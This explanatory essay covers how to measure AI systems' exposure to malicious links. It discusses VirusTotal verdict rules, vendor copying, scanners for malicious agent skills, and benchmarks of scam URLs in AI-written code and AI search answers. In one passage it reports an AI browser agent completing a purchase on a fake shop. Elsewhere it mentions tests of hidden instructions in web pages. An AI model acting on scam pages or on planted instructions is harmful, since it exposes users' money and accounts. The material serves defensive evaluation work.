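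*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they combined the verdicts, 50 used the any-vendor rule, as Chen and colleagues later did with their three detectors. In 24 papers, the rule required a fixed number of flags, always two or more, and in eight it required flags from a certain share of the engines (the vendors' scanning programs). Ten papers relied on engines that their authors considered reputable. Researchers usually picked the number of flags or the list of engines by hand, without testing it.

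### What each rule gives up

Suppose 70 vendors each catch 5% of harmful links and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of n vendors flags a harmless link is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is each vendor's false-alarm rate. For these 70 vendors, it is 6.8%. The last row of the table assumes five better vendors, which each catch 30% of harmful links and have the same false-alarm rate.

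| Rule | Harmful links caught | Harmless links flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any of 70 vendors | 97% | 6.8% |
| At least two of 70 | 87% | 0.23% |
| At least three of 70 | 69% | 0.005% |
| Any of five trusted vendors | 83% | 0.5% |

Requiring a second flag removes almost all the false alarms here and loses only a tenth of the harmful links, but the loss is larger for threats that few vendors recognise. In the study of NFT phishing, 26% of the pages had at least one detection after a week, but only 18% had two or more. Requiring a second flag would have lost nearly a third of the pages that the any-vendor rule caught.

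Even the any-vendor rule misses some threats. *Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023) describes a system that collects phishing reports from Twitter users. VirusTotal still missed 2,635 real phishing sites, or 7.44% of the reported URLs, when checked at least a week later.

### How vendors disagree about links

In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) set up their own phishing pages to test 68 vendors. They made 18 copies of a PayPal login page and 18 of a page from the IRS, the US tax agency, and put each copy on a new domain. The pages for each brand were identical, and none hid from scanners. The team submitted every page to VirusTotal twice a week for four weeks, and in the second week also sent each one directly to a single vendor.

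In the first two weeks, 53 of the 68 vendors flagged nothing. The best three each caught 26 of the 36 pages. Detection depended heavily on the brand. Several vendors flagged PayPal pages in the first week, but none flagged an IRS page until the team had submitted the pages to vendors directly. No rule for combining verdicts could have caught the IRS pages that week, because no vendor had flagged them.

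The paper gives conflicting figures for the PayPal pages. According to the text, each page had flags from at least ten vendors in the first week, but the vendor-by-vendor counts for the first two weeks add up to only 149 flags, or about eight per page. In the first week, a threshold of five flags would probably have caught most of the PayPal pages but would have caught none of the IRS pages. A fixed threshold can therefore make an AI system that recommends fake pages of famous brands look worse than one that recommends equally dangerous fake pages of less familiar brands.

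VirusTotal's results also differed from those of the vendors' own scanners. Google's scanner flagged one of the PayPal pages and one of the IRS pages when the team submitted them directly, but VirusTotal still showed Google's verdict as "benign" several days later. Seven other vendors gave inconsistent results. Peng and colleagues suggest that some vendors give VirusTotal a reduced version of their scanner or an older list. An evaluator who wants Safe Browsing's verdict should therefore query Google directly.

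A new link also needs two scans on VirusTotal. In the experiment, the results of Monday's scan did not appear in VirusTotal's database until the researchers requested another scan on Thursday. They submitted two other pages only once, and the results did not appear during four weeks of checking. An evaluator who submits a link once and then reads the report could mistake the missing results for a clean verdict.

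### Verdicts that change

Zhu and colleagues measured how often verdicts on files change by having 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows programs daily for more than a year. Users had first submitted the programs to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, and about half received at least one flag that day.

The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. More than two thirds of those changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but in about 15% of cases the same version of the engine, with the same update date, produced a different verdict on the same file.

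The table shows how many files had different combined labels on different days.

| Rule | Files whose label changed |
|---|---:|
| Any of 65 engines | 41.6% |
| At least 2 | 3.1% |
| At least 40 | 30.2% |
| At least 50 | 45.0% |
| Any of nine engines that earlier papers trusted | 1.8% |

Under the any-engine rule, one unstable engine can change a file's label. If the threshold is two, a file that ten engines flag keeps its label when one of them changes its verdict. Labels become unstable again at very high thresholds, because many malicious files have about 40 or 50 flags and their counts keep moving above and below the threshold.

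A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested accuracy on 120 new variants of known ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files for payment) and 236 harmless programs. For the 156 ordinary harmless programs, any threshold from 2 to 15 flags gave a good balance of precision and recall. The other 80 had scrambled code, which honest companies also use to protect their software. About a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70% of these 80 programs. Reaching 95% precision on them took a threshold of roughly 45 to 55 flags, which missed half of the ransomware.

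*Maat* (2020) found a similar pattern with Android apps. On recent, hand-labelled apps, thresholds of three or four engines were more accurate than the any-engine rule or a rule requiring half the engines. Each rule's accuracy also fluctuated within four months. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) partly attributes this to VirusTotal adding and removing engines over time, including some that had labelled the apps correctly. A threshold of four can therefore mean something different from one year to the next.

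Verdicts on links change too. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (Choo, Nabeel and colleagues, 2022) examined reports on 1.58 billion URLs from July 2019 to January 2022. On smaller sets of URLs whose correct verdicts were known, the best scanners were often poor when a URL first appeared and most accurate around the fifth day, so the one-week lookup works well for links. Some scanners kept flagging domains after they had ceased to exist. Peng and colleagues replaced their phishing pages with blank ones after two weeks and found no drop in the number of flags.

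### Why copied verdicts are not independent votes

In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet all flagged the same 14 of 18 PayPal pages and the same 12 of 18 IRS pages. Two vendors picking that many pages of each kind at random would choose the same set about once in 57 million tries. Another three vendors shared an identical set of 15 pages. The vendors in each group may copy from one another or buy the same list, and in either case three flags contain little more information than one.

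A second vendor's flag is weaker evidence if that vendor copies the first. Suppose one link in 1,000 is harmful, and a vendor flags 30% of harmful links and 0.3% of harmless ones. The vendor is 100 times as likely to flag a harmful link as a harmless one, so its flag multiplies the odds of harm by 100, and the probability rises from 0.1% to about 9%. A flag from a second, independent vendor of the same quality multiplies the odds by 100 again, which raises the probability to about 91%. If the second vendor only copies the first, the probability stays at about 9%.

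Copying can therefore make a threshold of two much less reliable. If the 70 vendors in the earlier example were 35 pairs with identical verdicts, every mistaken flag would come from at least two vendors and so meet the threshold. The rule would then flag 3.4% of harmless links instead of 0.23%, about 15 times as many.

Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of duplication among the engines that scan files. Sixteen of the 65 engines fell into five groups with nearly identical verdict histories. The largest group had six engines, including BitDefender, ESET and Emsisoft, and a typical pair in it had almost the same sequence of verdicts on 98% of the files. Some of the smaller groups are easy to explain. AVG and Avast, for example, belong to one company.

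Copying seems to be a bigger problem for phishing links than for malware links. Choo and colleagues found that 27% of the scanners that detected phishing URLs were highly correlated with another scanner, compared with 5% for malware URLs. Webroot and alphaMountain.ai gave similar verdicts on phishing, and Webroot's always came first, as one would expect if alphaMountain.ai learned from Webroot.

Two good scanners that work separately will flag many of the same links, so agreement doesn't prove copying. The type of threat each vendor names can help distinguish copying from independent agreement. Only 3% of scanners were highly correlated in whether they called a URL phishing or malware, so many that flagged the same links may have reached their verdicts differently. If two vendors match on both the links and the type of threat, it makes more sense to count them as one vote.

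Choo and colleagues also tested whether majority voting could identify the type of threat. It was right 81.72% of the time, while a model that grouped similar scanners and used details of the URL and its hosting was right 97.47% of the time. They tested only URLs already known to be malicious, so the results don't show that the same approach would reduce false alarms on harmless ones.

### Problems with trusted vendors

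Using a short list of good vendors avoids many weak and duplicated votes, but researchers don't agree on which ones belong on it. Zhu and colleagues found that only two of the five engines on one paper's trusted list were also on another's. In the papers about Windows malware, nine engines appeared on at least one trusted list. Several of them, including Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec, wrongly flagged most of the harmless programs with scrambled code. Another, F-Secure, often changed its verdict shortly after other engines did.

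A vendor can also be good at one kind of threat and poor at another. Choo and colleagues found that BitDefender did well on phishing URLs but badly on malware URLs. An evaluator testing a chatbot's login links and a coding assistant's downloads would need to choose vendors separately for each, using known examples, before looking at the AI output. Choosing afterwards makes it too easy to keep the vendors that give the expected answer.

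A strict vote among trusted vendors can be as damaging as a very high threshold. When Zhu and colleagues required all nine reputable engines to agree, they missed about half of the ransomware. Requiring only one or two of the nine to flag a file worked better, at least when the harmless programs were ordinary ones.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Zhang and colleagues counted a domain as malicious if at least two of VirusTotal's 97 vendors flagged it, which gave 439 malicious domains out of 125,555, or 0.35%. Suppose this rule wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless domains. Since nearly all the domains are harmless, about 250 of the 439 would be false alarms, and only about 190 would be malicious.

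The 0.2% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the rule's error rate on these domains. It isn't an extravagant one, since the 70 independent vendors in the invented example come out at 0.23% with a threshold of two. The result is very sensitive to it:

| Assumed share of harmless domains flagged | False alarms among the 439 | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 63 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 125 | 71% |
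| 0.2% | 251 | 43% |
| 0.3% | 376 | 14% |

A false-positive rate of 0.35% would account for every flagged domain. The study would then have found no malicious domains, even though the rule's specificity was 99.65%. False alarms could also inflate the rates for individual products, which run from 0.23% for Perplexity and Google to 0.42% for Bing. At the assumed false-positive rate of 0.2%, they would make up roughly half of Bing's rate and most of Perplexity's.

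The paper's own checks don't establish how many of the flagged domains are false alarms. Three of its researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen samples without seeing VirusTotal's labels and report 86% agreement. If the 100 were drawn from all the domains, there was about a 70% chance that they included none of the 439 flagged domains. A sample like that can show that VirusTotal is usually right about harmless domains, but not whether false alarms make up a tenth of the flagged domains or most of them.

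Zhang and colleagues also counted the domains at other thresholds. They found 4,414 flagged by at least one vendor, 646 by at least two, and 273 by at least three. The 646 should match the 439 in the main text but doesn't, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Requiring a third vendor's flag would probably remove many false alarms, but it would also remove some new scams that only two vendors had flagged.

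The paper supports its threshold of two by citing Peng and colleagues, who list the thresholds other researchers used but do not test which works best. It also cites Choo and colleagues, who argue against any fixed threshold. Two may still be a reasonable choice, but neither source shows that it is right for domains that appear in search results.

### Choosing a rule for links

The best rule depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a person will check every flagged link, the any-vendor rule is a good first filter because false alarms only take up the reviewer's time. If the harm rate is calculated automatically, requiring flags from two unrelated vendors is a better starting point, especially when harm is rare. Rare harm also makes hand-checking more practical, since a team could review all 439 domains in the Zhang study. Some answers would remain uncertain, because the experts working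 with Choo and colleagues could label only 773 of 3,800 URLs.

Vendors with nearly identical verdict histories should count as one vote. An evaluator can find these groups by comparing past verdicts on the same kind of link, and should repeat the comparison occasionally because the published groups are several years old.

Publishing the rate at one, two and three flags, along with each vendor's name, verdict and scan date, also lets readers apply a different rule without repeating the lookups. If one AI system looks safer than another at every threshold, the choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference, but if their order changes, the result depends on which threshold the evaluator chose.

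### Scanning files and agent add-ons

Agent skills are add-ons that give an AI agent written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. People share them in public registries such as ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent. An agent that installs a malicious skill may follow its instructions while it has access to the user's files and accounts, so several studies in 2026 tested whether scanners can distinguish malicious skills from safe ones.

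*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in the files. A static analyser searches the text and code for risky patterns without running anything. NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses whether a skill's instructions would give it too much power or hide what it does. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but in 81.9% of those cases only one did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was at most 0.082 for any pair of scanners.

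The registry's automated review, which uses a language model, classified 206 of the skills as malicious. The middle column below shows the share of all skills that each rule flags, and the last column shows how many of the 206 it catches. For two rules, the published totals allow only an upper limit.

| Rule | All skills flagged | Of the 206 "malicious" skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any of the three | 52.8% | 156 |
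| At least two | 9.6% | At most 34 |
| All three | 0.7% | At most 14 |
| VirusTotal alone | 7.7% | 150 |

Requiring two flags works badly here because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal may find a malicious program inside a skill whose instructions SkillSpector doesn't flag. A voting rule suits vendors that check for the same thing, but the results from these scanners need to be kept separate.

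VirusTotal's 150 out of 206 probably overstates its accuracy, because the registry's review received VirusTotal's verdict before making its own. Koc and colleagues describe the labels as automated verdicts, and their team includes staff from both NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation. The disagreement between the scanners is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on those labels.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners, again including VirusTotal, with human reviewers. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 ClawHub skills, or 38%. Two reviewers then examined 180 cases without seeing the scanners' verdicts and settled their differences by discussion. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. These figures don't measure the scanners' recall for malware across the registry, because "needs a closer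 look" is a broader category than "malicious" and the 180 cases came from a pool of only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly.

The pattern also appears outside ClawHub. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. All five agreed on just 33 malicious skills, and four agreed on 168.

False alarms are a serious problem for these tools. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

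| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| The same, with a language model | 85% | 40 of 60 |
| YARA, which matches patterns | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 |

Adding a language model made Cisco's scanner worse on both counts. The researchers used a small model that they ran themselves, so a stronger one might do better. Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 28%, would be too high for measuring rare harm. If 1% of the skills an AI system recommends are malicious, OSS-Detect-Backdoor would produce about 85 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught.

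*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) explains how some of these false alarms arise. A scanner reported 988 findings on the library of 163 research skills that the paper describes. Three of the scanner's rules repeatedly flagged a skill as stealing data because it read its own access key and contacted its own service, which is how a program normally logs in. A program that steals data may also read a key and contact a service, so the scanner would need information about who owns the service to tell the two apart.

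### Why a clean scan says little about new code

When an AI system has just written a file, neither a hash feed nor an antivirus engine can recognise it by exact match. The engine has to match part of the code to a known pattern or judge the code by its behaviour, and it may not apply those methods fully to a short script.

Some code is harmful only because of where it sends information. The trader's script contacted the thieves with the same kind of web request that many legitimate programs make. If the engine has no record that the address belongs to thieves, it may detect nothing unusual in the file. An evaluator should therefore extract the addresses from generated code and check them separately, as well as running or inspecting the code.

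First-day verdicts are also unreliable for files in general. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 81% of the programs that every engine cleared on the first day received at least one flag during the following year. Many of those flags disappeared the next day and were probably mistakes. Excluding these brief reversals, the figure was about 27%. Nobody established how many of the programs were malicious, so these figures measure how often a clean verdict changed, not how often it was wrong.

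The studies of agent skills give more direct evidence. In the Koc study, all three scanners failed to flag the same 50 of the 206 skills that the registry called malicious. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers examined skills that no scanner had flagged and judged that about 24% needed a closer look.

Sometimes a file counts as "not flagged" only because it has no current scan result. In the ClawHub data, VirusTotal had no result for 1,580 skills and an outdated one for another 233, and the agreement figures include all of these as not flagged. An evaluator should keep "scanned and not flagged" separate from "no result" and leave files with no result out of any count of clean files.

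## Building AI tests from feed entries

Researchers can use feed entries as test items for an AI system, as well as to judge its answers. In tests built this way, 4.24% of AI-written programs contained flagged links, 47% of AI search responses contained risky links, and AI browsers blocked only about 7% of phishing pages. All three results depend heavily on which entries the researchers included and which they left out.

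### When the same feed supplies the questions and the verdicts

Suppose fake bank pages and fake shops are equally common on the web, but a feed lists 60% of the bank pages and only 10% of the shops. Six out of every seven entries are then bank pages, and so are six out of seven questions in a test built from them. System A gives a harmful link in 10% of its answers about banking and 2% of its answers about shopping, while System B does the opposite. In this invented case, the measured harm rates are:

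| Questions | Verdicts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Half banking, half shopping | Careful check | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| From the feed | Careful check | 8.9% | 3.1% |
| Half banking, half shopping | The feed | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| From the feed | The feed | 5.2% | 1.2% |

If people ask about banking and shopping equally often, the two systems are equally dangerous, but the fully feed-based test makes A look more than four times as bad as B. Balancing the questions or checking the answers by hand narrows the gap, but either fix alone still leaves A looking almost three times as bad.

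The example assumes that the feed catches 60% of harmful bank links whatever the question is. In a real test, the AI system may return the page that the question was based on, which the feed will flag if the entry is still there. If the system instead returns a newer copy of the scam at another address, the feed may miss it. A system that repeats old, listed scams can therefore score worse than one that sends people to new scams the feed doesn't yet list.

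A test can be partly circular even when its questions and verdicts come from different feeds. For example, VirusTotal includes PhishTank's verdicts in its results, so a test that takes its questions from PhishTank and its verdicts from VirusTotal is partly checking PhishTank against itself.

### A harm rate for AI-written code

Chen and colleagues took their seed URLs from a list of 187,555 entries belonging to MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, and a list of 119,828 belonging to the security company PhishFort. Only 9% of the entries led to live pages with text that the team's crawler could read. Three language models then wrote programming requests based on those pages. The team instructed them to write prompts that were "most likely to direct" a model to the specific page and to include several of the page's keywords.

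This produced 265,114 prompts. The team gave them to four models, which wrote just over a million programs. The team then checked the URLs with Google Safe Browsing, ChainPatrol and SecLookup, and counted a URL as malicious if any of the three flagged it.

One seed page advertised YoMix, a service that mixes Bitcoin from different people to hide where it came from. From this page, GPT-4o mini wrote a request for a Python script that uses YoMix's programming interface. All four models answered with code containing a malicious address whose domain differed slightly from the seed's. Chen and colleagues' conference slides show a lookup of a YoMix address that ChainPatrol and SecLookup classified as malicious and Safe Browsing classified as safe. An evaluator using only Safe Browsing would have counted a program containing that address as harmless.

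The table gives the share of programs that the detectors flagged. Each row is a model that wrote prompts, and each column is a model that answered them.

| Prompts written by | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 4.51% | 4.47% | 3.76% | 4.02% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.94% | 5.28% | 4.64% | 4.64% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.54% | 3.56% | 3.29% | 3.19% |

The published 4.24% is the simple average of these 12 figures. Pooling all the programs gives a lower rate, 4.15%, because GPT-4o mini wrote the fewest prompts and its prompts had the highest rates.

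The choice of prompt writer affected the result more than the choice of tested model. Across all four tested models, the rate was 3.4% for prompts written by Llama and 5.1% for those written by GPT-4o mini. The tested models differed less, ranging from 3.8% for Llama to 4.5% for GPT-4o across all three prompt writers. An evaluator who tests two AI systems with prompts from different writers could easily rank them in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same prompts.

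Every prompt came from a scam page, so 4.24% is not the rate for ordinary programming work. The team's slides tie it to "sensitive topics frequently exploited by scammers". Estimating an everyday rate would require knowing how often real developers make requests like these, and the study has no data on real requests. As an invented example, if one request in 1,000 were of this kind and the rest never produced a flagged link, about one program in 24,000 would contain one.

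### Choosing prompts because earlier models failed

Chen and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark from the prompts that had caused the most trouble.

| Stage | Prompts |
|---|---:|
| All prompts | 265,114 |
| Flagged code from all four models | 3,150 |
| Of these, no scam URL or domain in the prompt (all kept) | 1,159 |
| Of these, scam URL or domain in the prompt (400 of 1,991 kept) | 400 |
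| Left after human review | 1,377 |

Chen and colleagues gave the 1,377 prompts to seven models released in 2025. The share of prompts that led to flagged code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In a summary for general readers, they describe the prompts as innocent questions any programmer might ask, and say that every model produced scam URLs between 13% and 47% of the time. These are failure rates on prompts from the worst 1.2% of the original set, but a reader could easily mistake them for everyday rates.

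The prompts also strongly steer the models towards the scam. Of the 1,377 prompts, 342 name a scam URL or domain. Some others name the scam's brand, such as a request for code that trades through "HalkBit" or checks in for a flight through "Skyroutez". If the brand exists only as a scam, there is no legitimate interface to find. A model might also produce the scam's domain by adding a common ending to the name, so a flagged link doesn't prove that the model had memorised the scam. About half of the benchmark concerns cryptocurrency and related services, which reflects the lists that supplied the seeds more than what programmers usually do.

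A later run shows how much the selection matters. GPT-4o's rate on the benchmark was 100% by construction, because the benchmark included only prompts for which GPT-4o and the other three models had all produced flagged code. When Chen and colleagues reran the prompts on GPT-4o in November 2025, about two months after the main test, the rate was 50%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime.

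Chance could produce the same fall without any update. Suppose a prompt has a 50% chance of producing flagged code each time a model answers it. It then has a one in 16 chance of doing so with all four models and getting into the benchmark. If it gets in, it still has only a 50% chance of producing flagged code with each model on the next run. The team had set the models to give their most likely answer, which should reduce the effect of chance, but it notes that hosted models' answers can still vary. The detectors' verdicts may also have changed between the two runs. Repeating each prompt several times on the same day would show how much of the fall was due to chance.

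The 50% figure is a better baseline than 100% for the newer models. DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst of them, did about as badly as GPT-4o did in November, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better.

Selection can also fill a benchmark with the detectors' mistakes. Suppose 1,000 prompts can lead to scams, and each of four models independently produces a harmful, flagged link for 40% of them. Another 50 prompts lead every model to link to the same honest service, which one detector lists by mistake. For any one model, 400 of the 450 flagged responses are harmful, so precision is 89%. But a benchmark that keeps only the prompts that get a flagged link from all four models would contain about 26 of the scam prompts and all 50 of the others, so two thirds of it would rest on a false alarm.

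The effect in the real benchmark is probably weaker, because the four models often produced the same scam domains, so the scam prompts would have survived the selection more often, but nobody has measured it. The paper says the influence of false positives and false negatives "has been reduced to a low level" because the team used three detectors from different companies. More detectors catch more scams, but they can't reduce false alarms when one flag is enough. Checking a random sample of the flagged links by hand would have shown how many were mistakes.

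Three reviewers read all 1,559 candidate prompts and removed 182 that asked for a summary of a website or for help with a manual task such as opening an account. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues had used all 1,559 prompts and reported rates from 12.7% to 43.8%. The worst rate rose by 3.5 percentage points after the removal, probably because the removed prompts rarely led to code with links in it. The review made the benchmark a fairer test of coding assistants, but it did not assess whether the links were harmful.

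The comparison between models is also more trustworthy than the rates. Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which two models got different verdicts. If both models recommend the same honest site and a detector wrongly flags it, the mistake doesn't affect the comparison. GPT-5 produced flagged code on 216 prompts where Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't, and Gemini did on 91 where GPT-5 didn't. A split that uneven would very rarely happen by chance. On the 637 prompts that all seven models completed, the split was 80 to 59, which could well be chance, so most of Gemini's lead came from refusing to answer.

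### What the 62 new scam domains show

The models produced some scam domains that were in neither of the seed lists. Chen and colleagues submitted live ones to MetaMask, which had confirmed 62 and added them to its list by the time the paper came out. This is good evidence that the seed lists had gaps and that a test can find scams outside its seed lists when different detectors judge the answers.

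The summary for general readers says that these sites had evaded conventional security tools for over a year. That overstates the finding, because the team identified a site only if at least one of its three detectors flagged it. The sites were missing from the seed lists but not from every feed. If a model recommended a scam that all three detectors missed, the study counted the program as harmless and left the scam out of its total of 62.

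### How 24,037 feed entries became 100 test sites

Feed entries go out of date quickly, so most of them are useless as test items. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the final version of a study of seven AI search engines, started with a month of entries from PhishTank, plus entries from 2024 in ThreatBook's malicious-website database and LevelBlue's threat-sharing community.

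| Feed | Entries | Left after automatic filters | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PhishTank | 17,225 | 353 | 2.0% |
| ThreatBook | 2,427 | 291 | 12.0% |
| LevelBlue | 4,385 | 147 | 3.4% |
| Total | 24,037 | 791 | 3.3% |

Hand checks and a keyword filter reduced the 791 to 325, and the team drew 100 of those at random. But the pool they drew from no longer had the same mix of sources as the original entries. PhishTank had supplied 72% of the original entries but 45% of those left after the automatic filters, while ThreatBook's share rose from 10% to 37%.

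The filters removed some kinds of threat almost completely. The team kept only pages that loaded normally and had a valid security certificate, which excluded everything that had gone offline. This step would also have excluded any cloaked page that showed the team's software an error message. The team then dropped links to cloud storage and link shorteners, which criminals use so that their links carry a trusted company's domain. It removed hacked pages on legitimate sites by hand. The paper gives one total for all the automatic filters, so readers can't tell how many live scams each one removed.

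The keyword filter could also have removed fake Google pages because of the brand they imitated. GPT-4o summarised each site in five keywords, and the team deleted a site if any of its keywords was on a list of uninformative words. The list included "error" and "expired", but also "google" and "portal".

Luo and colleagues had a good reason for most of these steps, because a sensible search can't be written from an error page. The remaining 100 sites were live scams with readable text, mostly on their own domains. Such sites are probably easier for a search engine to find than a page that lasts five hours, which would raise the measured rate. But hacked pages and shared hosts may be harder for a search engine to recognise as dangerous, so leaving them out would lower it. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

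### What the 47% of risky responses covers

When the team searched for things the scam sites offered, 47% of responses across all seven search engines contained at least one harmful link. This includes responses where the AI system warned about the link or where the link appeared only in the list of sources. About 34% of responses cited harmful content in the answer itself. Neither figure includes the separate tests in which the team pasted in URLs.

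The keywords came from the titles and headings of scam pages, so the searches matched those pages unusually well. A search for a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, might be the brand name followed by four phrases from the site. Someone who searches for a recipe or a train time is much less likely to get a scam.

Changing only the wording made a large difference. When Luo and colleagues turned each list of keywords into an ordinary question, 60 of 100 ChatGPT Search responses had no harmful link, up from 39. Grok, Perplexity, TextCortex and Copilot also improved, while Doubao and Kimi got worse.

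The questions are probably closer to real use than the keywords. In a survey by the team, 83% of people who used AI search said they asked ordinary questions, and 43% said they typed keywords. The team also found that 92.8% of its 500 keywords had search data in Google Trends. This shows people search for those words, but not that anyone types the same five together.

Because people judged the links, the verdicts were less circular than in a test that relies on lookups alone, although the annotators consulted PhishTank, among other aids, and it had also supplied some of the seeds. If three annotators couldn't decide about a link, the team counted it as harmless, which probably makes the rates slightly too low. The team ran all the searches within five days of collecting the data, so fewer scam sites had time to disappear.

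The comparison with Google and Bing needs more caution. According to the abstract of the final paper, AI search engines did better than traditional ones on safety. In their conference slides, however, Luo and colleagues say that the AI search engines were safer after the team had emailed the companies behind them. If those companies blocked the reported sites, the comparison shows how well they responded to the warning, not how their search engines would compare with Google on scams that nobody had reported to them.

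### When browsers face pages from a related list

AI browsers have a built-in assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user. In 2025 LayerX, which sells browser security, took 100 recent phishing pages from sites such as OpenPhish and PhishTank and opened them in five browsers, three of them AI browsers. AI Shield Daily (2026), a security blog, reports the results of a later test of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

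| Browser | Pages blocked, first test (100 pages) | Pages blocked, Atlas test (103 pages) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft Edge | 54% | about 53% |
| Google Chrome | 47% | about 47% |
| Dia | 46% | |
| Comet | 7% | |
| Genspark | 7% | |
| ChatGPT Atlas | | 6% |

The Chrome and Edge figures are almost the same in both tests. They may have been carried over from the first, although AI Shield Daily reports that all three browsers faced the same attacks.

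The source of the test pages can change which browser scores higher. Suppose 1,000 phishing pages are online and two browsers each block 250 of them. A public feed lists 300 of the 1,000. The first browser's blocklist draws on many of the same reports as the feed, so it blocks 200 of those 300 pages. The second browser's blocklist is unrelated to the feed, so it blocks about 75 of them. A tester who takes pages from the feed would find that the first browser blocks 67% and the second about 25%, even though they protect people equally well.

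It is hard to say how much this helped Chrome, because Google does not publish a full list of its blocklist's sources, but reports to one anti-phishing organisation often seem to reach others. *ReDence* found its sites without using a feed, and Safe Browsing blocked 44.1% of those that tried to steal credentials. That is close to the 47% here, so any advantage the choice of source gave Chrome may have been small.

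The bias is more serious when the test compares a browser that uses a blocklist with one that tries to recognise scams from the page itself. Every page in the test was already on a public list, which gives the blocklist an advantage it wouldn't have against a new scam. LayerX also tried a phishing link that wasn't yet known, and all the browsers let it through.

A related list can't explain why Comet and Genspark did so badly. Both are built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, but neither showed Google's warning for any of the 100 pages. The few pages they stopped had faulty connections or certificates. LayerX concludes that the two browsers don't use Safe Browsing. But Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* reports that Guardio, another security company, found Safe Browsing active in Comet, although it failed to stop a page that it should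 have blocked. Comet's settings also showed the protection as switched on. The feature may have been present but not working properly.

In either case, the 7% measures whether the browser used a blocklist, and the AI assistant had no part in it. To learn how the assistant behaves, a tester has to give it a task. Guardio asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop, and Comet filled in the payment details and completed the purchase.

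LayerX has a commercial interest in these results, because it says in the same report that its own browser add-on caught 98% of phishing attempts. The report doesn't give the add-on's false-alarm rate, and a product that blocked every page would score 100%. If the add-on uses OpenPhish or PhishTank data, the choice of test pages would also favour it.

Some comparisons are also weaker than they look. Edge did better than Chrome on about 14 pages and worse on about 6, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. With Comet or Genspark, a user would have reached 93 phishing pages instead of the 53 reached with Chrome, which is 75% more. The report says these browsers are up to 85% more vulnerable than Chrome, but 85% is how many fewer pages they blocked, 7 instead of 47. The gap between Chrome and Comet is still far too large to be due to chance.

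### Rules for building a test set

The questions and the verdicts should come from feeds that don't share entries. Before the test, an evaluator can check whether one feed copies the other by looking for entries in the same order or with the same mistakes. Afterwards, it helps to report flagged links that were in the feed used for the questions separately from those that weren't. If nearly all the flagged links were in that feed, the test has mainly measured how often the AI system repeats known scams.

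The evaluator should give a reason for each exclusion, count the entries it removed from each feed, and keep those entries so that someone else can check what was lost. If PhishTank supplied 72% of the original entries but only 45% of the test items, giving its results more weight can correct the balance between feeds. Weighting can't restore a kind of scam that the filters removed entirely, so it is better to write some questions about it by hand. For instance, a hacked page on a college's website suggests a question about the college.

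The test also needs threats from outside the feeds. One option is to ask the AI ordinary questions, as Netcraft did when it asked where to log in to well-known brands. Another is to collect scams from victims' reports or from new websites that reviewers have checked. This is especially useful for fake shops and job scams, since feeds list few of them.

Researchers can also make their own test pages. Luo and colleagues put up harmless demonstration sites, including one for an invented cryptocurrency platform and another that falsely claimed to be the official source on an invented subject. All eight models they tested through Perplexity repeated unsafe code from the cryptocurrency site and accepted the other site's false claim. A feed would probably not have flagged any of these answers, but the researchers knew which ones were wrong because they had written the pages.

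*SafeSearch* (2025) does this on a larger scale, with 300 test cases in five categories, including misinformation and hidden instructions in web pages. The tests run in an isolated sandbox that keeps the unsafe pages away from real users. In the worst result, GPT-4.1 mini gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of cases. This rate doesn't reflect everyday use either, because every test exposed the model to an unreliable website.

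A benchmark of hard prompts is useful for comparing models, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the harm rate in ordinary use. An evaluator who wants both should keep a random sample of all the prompts alongside the hard ones. To give a rate for ordinary use, that sample has to come from real requests, including the many that have nothing to do with scams. The models that helped select the hard prompts need to be run again before anyone compares them with newer models.

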